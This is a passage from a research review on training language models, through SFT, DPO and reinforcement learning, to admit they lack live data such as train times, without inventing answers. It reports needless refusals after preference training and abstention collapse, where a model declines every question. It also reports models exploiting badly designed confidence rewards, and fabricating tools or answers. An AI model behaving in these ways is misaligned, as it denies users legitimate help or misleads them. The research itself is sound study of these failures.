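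Higher probabilities don't necessarily mean more invented times, because sharpening favours whichever reply was already most likely. If a model was slightly more likely to refer the user to the departure board than to give an exact time, sharpening would make it refer them to the board more often.

### More confident, but not always quicker to answer

Moon's abstention figures show that calibration is a poor predictor of a model's behavior. After preference training, OLMo 3 was more overconfident, but it also abstained on 70% of the trivia questions, up from 48%. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also became more overconfident, but their abstention rates barely changed. Moon notes that these two models have nearly the same post-training recipe, so their results are not fully independent.

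He also scored the answers with a penalty of three points for each error, which matches a 75% threshold. All four series scored better after preference training. OLMo 3 improved most, from −0.79 to −0.28 per question. Every checkpoint still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Tülu 3 abstained on only about 5% of the trivia questions, but its recall on *AbstentionBench* was 0.51 at the same model size. The types of question may explain the gap. To abstain on an obscure trivia question, a model has to detect that it lacks that particular fact, whereas the wording of a request for a current score, or of "When is the next train?", provides a clue that it lacks the answer. Results from trivia could therefore make models look more likely to invent a train time than they are.

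One stage-by-stage result does concern a real-time question. When asked for the current year, OLMo 2 tended to answer 2023 both before and after preference training.

### Prompts can matter more than a training stage

*AbstentionBench* also tested a long system prompt. It told the models that they had no internet access, gave December 2023 as the date of their last update, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions instead of guessing. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. The prompt contained many other instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The paper expresses doubt that the prompt made the models any better at reasoning about uncertainty.

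A similar instruction worked badly on ordinary factual questions. Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B Instruct to say it didn't know whenever it was unsure. This removed less than 6% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. The model followed a rule about a recognizable type of question more easily than one about the limits of its own knowledge.

In Moon's experiments, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" had a larger effect than any stage of training. It raised average abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the stated odds. A comparison of checkpoints that uses a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the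 training. For real-time questions, the safest approach would be to repeat the test with several prompts, including one that doesn't mention abstaining, because passengers rarely mention it in their questions.

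## Experiments that train models to say they lack live data

A released checkpoint shows the combined effect of a training stage and its data. In a controlled experiment, researchers can choose to reward a model for admitting that it can't look something up. The experiment closest to the train question is in *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark and training set for models that use software tools. The researchers trained one version of a model to imitate such admissions and another to prefer them to invented answers.

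### Four types of response

A tool in this setting is a function that the model can call by writing its name and the details it needs, such as a weather service and a city. Each When2Call question comes with descriptions of the available tools, if there are any, and four prepared responses. Suppose a user asks for the next train to Manchester, and the model's only tool lists the facilities at each station. The four responses could be:

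| Response type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | "The next train is at 14:37." |
| Tool call | A request to the station facilities tool |
| Follow-up question | "Which station are you leaving from?" |
| Unable to answer | "I'm sorry, I can't look up train departures." |

Here the right choice is "unable to answer". If the model had a departures tool, the right choice would be to call it, or to ask a follow-up question if the tool needed a station the user hadn't named.

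In When2Call, answering a question directly is never correct. Ross and colleagues took questions from existing tool-use collections and used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to remove those that a well-informed model could answer by itself. Of the 3,652 test questions, 2,178 need real-time information, 534 need a database and 940 need something else, such as specialised software. An available tool fits the question in 1,295 cases, a necessary detail is missing in 1,062, and no available tool can help in the other 1,295.

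The rate of direct answers only approximates the fabrication rate, because not every direct answer is an invention. For example, the filter's instructions classed a shop's opening hours as real-time information, although a model could have learned them in training. Some of the prepared direct answers were also vague. If the reply to a request to forecast tree growth in Yellowstone is that the trees will grow a moderate amount, it counts as an invention, although it contains no exact detail.

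### What the preference pairs rewarded

Mixtral also wrote the responses. For direct answers, its instructions were to assume that the assistant knew the answer, guess any missing information and leave out disclaimers about accuracy. Following these instructions would likely produce invented exact details. For "unable to answer", it had to explain in no more than 40 words that the assistant couldn't perform the task. The instructions didn't mention pointing to a live source, so the training rewarded the model for abstaining with a reason rather than for referring users to one.

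Each preference pair contained the correct response and one of the three wrong types, picked at random. The preference data included 3,000 questions that no available tool could answer, so roughly 1,000 pairs trained the model to prefer admitting this over inventing an answer. The other pairs for these questions trained it to prefer the admission over a useless tool call or a pointless follow-up question. To preserve the model's ability to use tools, Ross and colleagues added pairs that trained it to prefer a correct tool call over a copy with an error, such as a wrong value.

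The experiment shows what happens when preferences favour an admission that the model lacks live data. No human rater compared these responses, so the experiment can't show whether real raters would favour one.

### Results for the 8B model

Ross and colleagues trained three versions of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B. They trained the baseline with SFT on existing tool-use data, and the second version with SFT on a mixture that also included When2Call examples. For the third, they started from the baseline and applied reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a method related to DPO, to the When2Call preference pairs.

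| Measure | Baseline SFT | SFT with When2Call | Preference training on When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on When2Call | 31.9 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| Invented tool calls when no tool was offered | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary tool calls | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

F1 combines precision and recall for one type of response:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average F1 across types. In these results, the average includes direct answers, whose F1 is always zero because they are never correct. Without that zero, the three scores would be 42.5, 65.9 and 69.8.

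Adding When2Call to SFT lowered the larger model's accuracy on ordinary tool calls, measured on a separate benchmark, by almost five points. Preference training avoided that loss. It only partly did so for the 4B model, which scored 57.9% at baseline, 51.7% after SFT with When2Call and 54.0% after preference training.

The rate of invented tool calls fell from 7.0% to 1.2%, but on only 258 questions, so the drop is from 18 cases to three. An invented tool call is also a different fault from an invented departure time. Software can reject a call to a railway tool that doesn't exist before the user sees a time, whereas a time invented in a direct answer goes straight to the user.

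The paper's appendix lists the responses that each version chose, including direct answers. These are the choices on the 1,295 questions that no available tool could answer:

| Chosen response | Baseline SFT | SFT with When2Call | Preference training on When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 181 (14.0%) | 121 (9.3%) | 90 (6.9%) |
| Tool call | 537 (41.5%) | 282 (21.8%) | 106 (8.2%) |
| Follow-up question | 359 (27.7%) | 372 (28.7%) | 249 (19.2%) |
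| Unable to answer | 218 (16.8%) | 520 (40.2%) | 850 (65.6%) |

Preference training on these pairs halved the rate of invented answers compared with the baseline, but it beat SFT with When2Call by only 2.4 percentage points. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the two sets of choices are treated as independent. Ross and colleagues report a single figure for each model, so another training run might give a different gap.

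The preference-trained version chose "unable to answer" 330 more times than the version with SFT on When2Call. Only 31 of those extra admissions correspond to fewer direct answers, while 176 correspond to fewer tool calls and 123 to fewer follow-up questions. Most of the improvement was therefore in how the model handled tools, which a chatbot without tools would hardly need.

Across all 3,652 questions, direct answers fell from 206 (5.6%) to 144 (3.9%) with SFT and to 122 (3.3%) with preference training.

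### The cost in needless refusals

When a tool did fit the question, the baseline wrongly chose "unable to answer" seven times and the version with SFT on When2Call nine times. The preference-trained version did so 138 times, in 11% of these cases. At that rate, a model with a live rail feed would wrongly decline about one in nine questions about departures.

Abstention recall rose from 40% after SFT with When2Call to 66% after preference training, but precision fell from 96% to 78%. When a tool fitted the request, the preference-trained model chose the correct call 77% of the time, down from 88% after SFT. This decline doesn't appear on the separate benchmark of ordinary tool calls, perhaps because that benchmark doesn't give the model a ready-made refusal to choose.

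### Whether the method made the difference

The SFT and preference-trained models compared on When2Call differed in more than training method. The SFT data had 6,000 examples, with 2,000 for each type of correct response, including "unable to answer". The preference data had 10,500 examples, and "unable to answer" was correct in 3,000 of them, 50% more than in the SFT data. Preference training was also a separate final stage, while the SFT examples were mixed with other data. Either difference could explain part of the preference-trained model's lead.

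Each preference pair also includes a wrong response, which the SFT examples lack. That may be a real advantage of the method. To isolate it, Ross and colleagues would have needed another version with a final stage of SFT on only the correct responses from the same pairs.

Another concern is the scoring. The benchmark calculates the probability that the model gives to each of the four prepared texts and treats the most likely one as its choice, rather than scoring an answer the model writes. A model could rank "unable to answer" above the other three and still write something different when generating its own answer. Training on similarly worded responses could also raise the score without changing the model's behaviour much.

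Ross and colleagues checked this by having the models write their own replies to 300 of the questions, which GPT-4-Turbo then sorted into the four types. The 8B model's F1 was 34.8 at baseline, 57.1 after SFT with When2Call and 66.1 after preference training. For the 4B model, the scores were 27.9, 48.6 and 64.3. At both sizes, preference training beat SFT by more than it had in the main test, so its advantage doesn't come only from the fixed texts. But the paper doesn't break these scores down by response type, and they could have risen without any fall in invented answers.

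Ordinary preference training doesn't seem to be enough for this test. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained with DPO, chose "unable to answer" on only 50 of the 1,295 questions that no available tool could answer, and chose a tool call on 1,030. Yet the same model had abstained on 64% of the questions in *AbstentionBench*. The tool descriptions in the prompt may have made it more likely to call a tool, whether or not the tool could help.

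### Retraining with other preference methods

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained two much smaller models on the same When2Call preference data. They compared several preference methods with a form of fine-tuning that sets limits for each training question. The model has to stay as close as possible to its original version, subject to two conditions:

(1/|y|) × log P(correct response) ≥ −2

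(1/|y|) × log P(wrong response) ≤ −20

Here |y| is the length of the response in tokens. The geometric average of the token probabilities must be at least 13.5% for a correct response and at most about two in a billion for a wrong one. Each training question has its own penalty weight, which rises while the model breaks a limit. This focuses training on difficult questions, where a method based only on the average across questions could leave large errors.

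These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Unable to answer | Follow-up question | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.3 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.4 |
| SimPO | 76.7 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 81.9 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| CPO | 86.7 | 72.9 | 80.8 |
| Limits on average | 87.1 | 60.2 | 77.1 |
| Limits for each question | 79.1 | 77.2 | 79.3 |

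Every method made the model much better at recognising when it couldn't answer, though DPO and CPO scored 14 points apart on "unable to answer". Setting limits only on average gave the best score in that category but the worst on follow-up questions, and the follow-up score varied widely between runs.

The methods also differ in how they change the probability of each response. DPO and SimPO try to widen the gap between the correct and the wrong response, and a model can do this while making both less likely. Hounie and colleagues found that SimPO lowered the probability of both. On the train question, a model could become much less likely to say "14:37" and somewhat less likely to say "I can't look up departures". The lost probability would have to go to other replies, and some of those might contain a different invented time, which a test with four fixed responses wouldn't detect.

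CPO counters this with an extra term that raises the probability of the correct response, as SFT does. Its high score suggests that combining imitation with comparison works well here. But Hounie and colleagues didn't test plain SFT on the correct responses, so their results can't separate the effects of imitation and comparison either.

They also report that hallucinations, which they define as direct answers, fell from 52.3% to 5.3% with DPO and to 0.2% with limits for each question. These figures probably aren't a reliable count of invented answers. The same column gives 19.0% and 1.2% for the 8B model that Ross and colleagues trained, and those are its rates of invented tool calls. The untrained Llama model's figures don't fit the definition well either. If 52.3% of its choices had been direct answers and 47.6% had been correct, nearly all its remaining choices would have been right,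 which is hard to reconcile with F1 scores below 9 on two of the three types.

### Rewarding success with tools

Training can also have the opposite effect. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models on 296 requests that each needed a particular tool, such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" In one condition the model had no tools, and in another it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each reply invented a tool and its output, or misused the irrelevant one.

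They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, rewarding success. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other acted directly.

| Training | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
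| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The model that began by reasoning became better at the task but far worse at recognising that it had no suitable tool. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics also raised hallucination rates, even though those problems involved no tools. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more closely associated with the increase than reinforcement learning in general is.

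That conclusion needs some caution because the version with reasoning also learned the task much better, so it may have picked up more of the habit of using tools. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, invented a tool in 4.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, so reasoning evidently doesn't have to lead to failure rates as high as the earlier model's.

All of this training rewarded the model for completing tasks. It did not compare inventions with honest admissions, so it was not preference training. Yin and colleagues did try DPO, which reduced hallucinations substantially but also made the model considerably less useful. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly. These results agree with When2Call on both the benefit and the drawback of preference training, but the benchmark behind them tests for invented tools and might miss a model that just replied "3:47 PM".

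### Learning when a dated question has no answer

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for abstaining, but on questions about the past, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina in a given period. This is a different team from the one that studied hedges in preference data. The model usually received a document to consult and had to reply "No Answer" if there was no correct answer. This tests careful reading of dates, so a model can pass by noticing that a document doesn't contain the answer, without learning that some questions need a live source.

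The study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning that scored answers by a fixed rule. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. On a question with an answer, an exact match earned 2 points, and a partial match in wording earned less. A wrong "No Answer", or an answer to an unanswerable question, earned nothing. Using the right format earned an additional half-point.

The mix of training questions decides which habit this rule encourages. If a share u of the questions has no answer, a model that always abstains earns u points on average. A model that always answers earns 2q(1 − u), where q is its chance of an exact match on answerable questions, leaving partial credit aside. Answering pays better when

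q > u / (2(1 − u))

In the easier set of training questions, 12.4% had no answer, so answering every question earned a higher reward if the model was right just over 7% of the time. When 50% of the questions had no answer, the model had to be right half the time for answering everything to earn more.

A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the original mix, correctly abstained on 123 of 322 unanswerable test questions and needlessly abstained on 228 others. After training on the balanced mix instead, it abstained on all 2,866 test questions. A developer who trained a chatbot on too many questions about live departures could similarly end up with one that refuses to discuss timetables at all.

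Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced needless abstentions but also made the model answer more of the questions it should have declined. Reinforcement learning did better than SFT at abstaining on the easier questions and worse on the harder ones. However, the reinforcement learning version was first trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

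Abstaining also transferred badly to other subjects. On SQuAD, a reading test about other subjects, the untrained 1.5B model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions. After SFT on the easier dated questions, it abstained on 1,052. After reinforcement learning on those questions, it abstained on only 11, even though Zhou and colleagues had rewarded correct abstention throughout. Success on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of success on another, and a model that learns to abstain on weather questions might still invent departure times.

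### The missing matched test

Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of SFT and preference training on everyday questions about trains, opening hours or broadcasts. Several studies are similar but differ in an essential way.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses the same prompt for both kinds of training, so the prompt can't explain a difference between their results. But the prompt tells the model to answer directly if no tool applies, so a model that replied "The next train is at 14:37" without a timetable tool would be following instructions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, says that a small amount of DPO after SFT reduced invented tool calls, in one setting from 1.25% to zero. The test questions were reasoning problems, which a model can often solve without a tool.

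When2Call is still the closest match because most of its questions need real-time information and its preference pairs include invented answers. However, its "unable to answer" responses don't name a live source, which is what a passenger needs most. A model could get a perfect score by replying "I can't perform that task" to every question its tools couldn't answer.

An experiment to fill this gap would need one starting model and one set of paired replies. In each pair, one reply would invent a detail, such as a 14:37 train departure, and the other would give the usual interval between trains and refer the user to the departure board. One copy of the model would train by SFT on the good replies, and another by DPO on the good replies paired with the inventions. A third copy, trained to prefer bare refusals to inventions, would show whether the wording of the preferred reply matters as much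 as the training method. Because abstention transfers poorly, the test should also include subjects absent from the training data, such as pharmacy opening hours if the training covered trains.

The test would use free-text replies, first with tools off and then with tools on. Limited computing power need not prevent testing small models, since Hounie and colleagues ran their experiments on a quarter of a single graphics processor.

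## Experiments that compare preference and supervised training on factual questions

Researchers can check a model's answers about trivia, school mathematics or the contents of a photograph at any time, because the correct answers don't change by the hour. This has let them compare training methods more closely on these questions than anyone has on train times. The results show how preference training affects a model's confidence in general, and they depend heavily on which answers were rejected in training.

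### The same examples, three kinds of training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. They trained one copy with SFT, one with DPO, and one with reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They measured confidence from the model's probabilities. On multiple-choice tasks, this was the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. On trivia and mathematics, the model first wrote an answer and then had to say whether it was correct, and its confidence was

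P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

These are the averages across the seven tasks. The last column is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
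| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues found that calibration error fell under SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the confidence ranking got worse only under DPO. They conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning make confidence less reliable, but it is safer to conclude that SFT improved calibration much more than the other two methods. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison didn't begin from a neutral baseline.

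A simple case explains the advantage of SFT. Suppose 30% of the model's answers to some kind of question are right, and it can't tell which. SFT works best when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples, so it learns to give "Yes" a probability of 30%. In reinforcement learning, a model that says "Yes" with probability s earns an average of

0.3s + 0.7(1 − s) = 0.7 − 0.4s

This is highest when s is zero, so the model learns to say "No" every time. DPO has a similar effect. At its optimum, it multiplies the odds of "Yes" by (0.3/0.7)^(1/β). With β at 0.05, as in this experiment, that factor is about four in 100 million.

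The trivia results show the same pattern. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. After DPO, the four lowest groups had an average confidence of 0.000, although 14–27% of their answers were right. DPO had made the model underconfident about those answers, so preference training doesn't always raise confidence.

After DPO, calibration error on trivia without supporting documents fell from 0.255 to 0.172, although accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 53.3%. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the lower calibration error on these questions, though Xie and colleagues give it as the reason calibration error fell after DPO. A more likely cause is that some of the training pairs taught the model to judge its own answers, by marking the correct verdict as preferred over the wrong one.

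### When the rejected answer is an empty string

For the trivia and mathematics questions themselves, the preferred reply was a correct answer that the model had generated, and the rejected reply was an empty string. Those pairs never compared a correct answer with a wrong one or with "I don't know". They taught the model to prefer a correct answer to an empty reply, which chatbots rarely give anyway. DPO could satisfy such a pair just by making an empty reply even less likely.

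A pair with an empty rejected reply would be equally uninformative for the train question. If the preferred reply were "The next train is at 14:37", DPO would favour the invented time. If the preferred reply pointed to the departure board, DPO would favour that, but the model would get no direct signal that 14:37 was worse.

The use of empty strings as rejected replies doesn't clearly explain the worse ranking after DPO. Nearly all of the average drop came from mathematics, where the rejected replies were empty and the score fell from 0.773 to 0.629. But trivia without documents also had empty rejected replies, and its score rose from 0.829 to 0.851. On the other tasks, the rejected replies were wrong labels picked at random, and the results were also mixed.

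Xie and colleagues also ran a test in which the model fetched documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the SFT version fetched documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain available from fetching them every time. The starting model's confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased its lookups from 25% to 31% of questions. The researchers didn't run this test on the DPO version.

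### Pairs that prefer the true reply

In ordinary preference data, the preferred reply is sometimes the false one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) modified DPO to address this. They took pairs from a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o-mini label every reply as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred reply was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. To create more false replies, they also had a language model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 contained one factual and one hallucinated reply. In the rest, both replies had the same label.

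Their second change was to the loss for each pair:

−log σ(β(m − λ × Δh))

Here m measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. Δh is 1 if only the rejected reply is hallucinated and 0 if both replies have the same label, in which case this is ordinary DPO.

In ordinary DPO, a pair of replies has less influence on the model as m grows. If β were 0.1, for example, a pair with m at 50 would have less than 1% of its maximum influence. With λ at 100, the value in the main experiments, the same pair would still have 99%. The training therefore keeps separating true and false replies long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

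| Model | Hallucination rate before | After standard DPO | After factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models but lowered it in Qwen3-8B. The modified version ended below the starting rate in every model except Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen3-8B, the margin mattered more than the swapped labels. Swapping alone brought the rate to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and the two together to 8.4%.

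The large drop for Qwen3-8B didn't carry over to AlpacaEval, a separate set of general prompts, where its rate was 1.7% before training, 2.0% after standard DPO and 3.0% after the modified version. Qwen3-8B's share of unhelpful replies on the original test set also fell, from 49.2% to 12.4%, so the training may have fixed broader problems with its answers there.

The scoring is another reason for caution, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. Any reply it scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality counted as hallucinated. In one example, it gave 1 to a reply that went along with a request to break into encrypted communications and 9 to a reply that declined, so its scores didn't depend on facts alone. However, its grades correlated fairly well with human grades on a sample (0.8).

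The labelling instructions classed a reply as hallucinated if it was unverifiable, vague or incomplete, which could also cause trouble with real-time questions. An invented departure time such as 14:37 should be labelled hallucinated, but "Trains usually run every 15 minutes, so check the departure board" might be too. If both were, training would reward whichever reply was originally preferred. If the labeller missed the invention and marked only the deferral as incomplete, the swap would make the invented time the preferred reply. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't explicitly cover whether a fact is current.

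### Hedges learned from a judge

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images, where a typical hallucination is an object that isn't in the picture. They examined a preference dataset rated by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images. Among pairs of replies of similar length, the preferred ones contained 2,664 hedges, such as "appears to be", and the rejected ones contained 1,794.

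They then used DPO to train an image-reading model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on pairs labelled this way. Its hedging more than doubled:

| Test set | Hedges, before → after | Replies with a hedge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 → 3,075 | 79% → 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 → 1,046 | 77% → 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 → 142 | 11% → 55% |

If the model hedged because it was uncertain, its hedges would cluster around the objects it got wrong. Liang and colleagues don't report whether they did. On two of the test sets, though, almost every reply now contained a hedge, so users could no longer learn much from whether a reply contained one. The hedge counts also aren't adjusted for length, and longer descriptions have room for more hedges.

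Another experiment suggests that the judges were rewarding style. Liang and colleagues took 96 replies and added hedges, a stock opening phrase and a sentence of filler, without adding or removing any objects. Three newer judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, each scored the edited replies about 0.2 points higher on average. Because the hedges and the filler were added together, the experiment can't show which of them raised the scores. A judge could also reasonably be more lenient about a bench that "appears to be" there than about one the model says is there.

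The best evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who labelled the pairs using a score for how closely the model's internal activity for a reply matched its activity for the image, instead of a judge's ratings. The preferred and rejected replies then had almost the same number of hedges (3,032 and 2,977). On Object HalBench, 52.7% of the untrained model's replies mentioned an object that wasn't there. DPO on the judge's ratings reduced this to 43.7%, and DPO on the new labels reduced it to 18.7%, although the model also mentioned fewer of the real objects on AMBER. The extra hedges therefore seem to reflect mostly the judge's style, and they weren't necessary for the model to become more accurate.

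### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also score the confidence that a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, and its average reward is then p².

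If a departure time has a 5% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.81 for stating it with 95% confidence and 0.0025 for stating it with 5% confidence. The reward therefore strongly discourages a confident "14:37". But pointing to the departure board scores at most 0 if it counts as a wrong answer, so "14:37, confidence 5%" still scores very slightly higher. This reward trains the model to attach an honest warning to an invented time, but not to leave the time out.

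If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a model would earn more for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence (0) than for an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right (−0.19 on average). *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards of this kind and lose accuracy mainly on harder questions.

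Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They compared their reward with ordinary RLVR, which scores only correctness:

| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
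| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR improved calibration on the kind of question used in training and worsened it on other kinds. Xie and colleagues tested their models only on the tasks used in training, so their results may be better than they would be on new subjects. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the Brier reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

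### Rewards for "I don't know"

Other researchers reward abstention itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with other kinds of training on four sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without documents to consult:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
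|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for anything but a correct answer | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for "I don't know" | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the score for "I don't know" from −1 to 0 had a large effect. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group of eight replies to the train question contains one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". If "I don't know" scores −1, the average is −0.75, so training favours the lucky guess and discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers. If it scores 0, the average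 is −0.625, so training favours the abstention too.

This works only if the model already abstains sometimes. If it abstains in 1% of its replies, about 8% of groups of eight replies will contain an abstention. *KARL* (2026) describes the opposite problem, abstention collapse, in which the model abstains every time. All the replies in a group then earn the same reward, so learning stops. Always abstaining would be acceptable for questions about live departures, but it would make the model useless for ordinary trivia.

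Developers can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining by changing the size of the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the reward during training according to how the model's sampled replies to each question turned out. This beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test datasets.

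Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, addressed a fault that *AbstentionBench* had also found, in which a model notices that information is missing and then guesses anyway. Their reward was

0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is zero. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then correctly abstains scores 0.625. If it instead stops at sentence 6 and abstains, it scores 0.92.

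Across four reasoning models, training with a reward for both correctness and efficiency raised abstention recall by an average of 14.7 percentage points and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. The efficiency term was probably not the main reason for the better abstention, because a reward for correctness alone raised recall even more on the *AbstentionBench* questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and both rewards gave credit for recognising them. The efficiency term mainly saved computing time, and it preserved slightly more accuracy on the answerable *AbstentionBench* questions.

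### Chosen and rejected answers side by side

| Study | Preferred or rewarded | Rejected or penalised | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, DPO on trivia | The model's own correct answer | An empty string | Calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.172, accuracy hardly changed |
| Chaduvula and colleagues, standard DPO | The preferred reply, whether true or false | The other reply | Hallucination rose in five of seven models |
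| Chaduvula and colleagues, modified DPO | A reply labelled factual | A reply labelled hallucinated | Hallucination fell in six of seven models |
| Liang and colleagues, DPO | The description GPT-4V rated higher | The description it rated lower | Hedges rose 2.3-fold |
| Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A correct answer with matching confidence | A confident error | Calibration error of 0.03, against 0.37 with RLVR |
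| Wei and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A correct answer, then "I don't know" | A wrong answer | Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A correct answer or abstention, with short reasoning | A guess or a needless abstention | Abstention recall rose by 14.7 points |

Several results seem to conflict because the training rewarded different things. SFT gave the best calibration in the experiment by Xie and colleagues but the most wrong answers in the one by Wei and colleagues. Xie and colleagues trained the model on correct answers it had produced itself and on examples of judging answers right or wrong. Wei and colleagues supplied the correct answer to every question, including those the model couldn't have answered, so the model learned to answer whether or not it knew.

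The source of the training examples can matter even when every example is correct. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the mathematics dataset's solutions, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but when they trained it on solutions it had generated itself, its accuracy rose to 94.6%. The source of the examples may explain why SFT on factual replies reduced accuracy in experiments by Chaduvula and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 39.3%, while their modified DPO raised it to 58.5%.

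Wei and colleagues used a reward for accuracy that counted every "I don't know" as a failure, and it eliminated abstention. Abstention increased under Tsvilodub and colleagues' accuracy reward, which counted "I don't know" as correct when the question had no answer.

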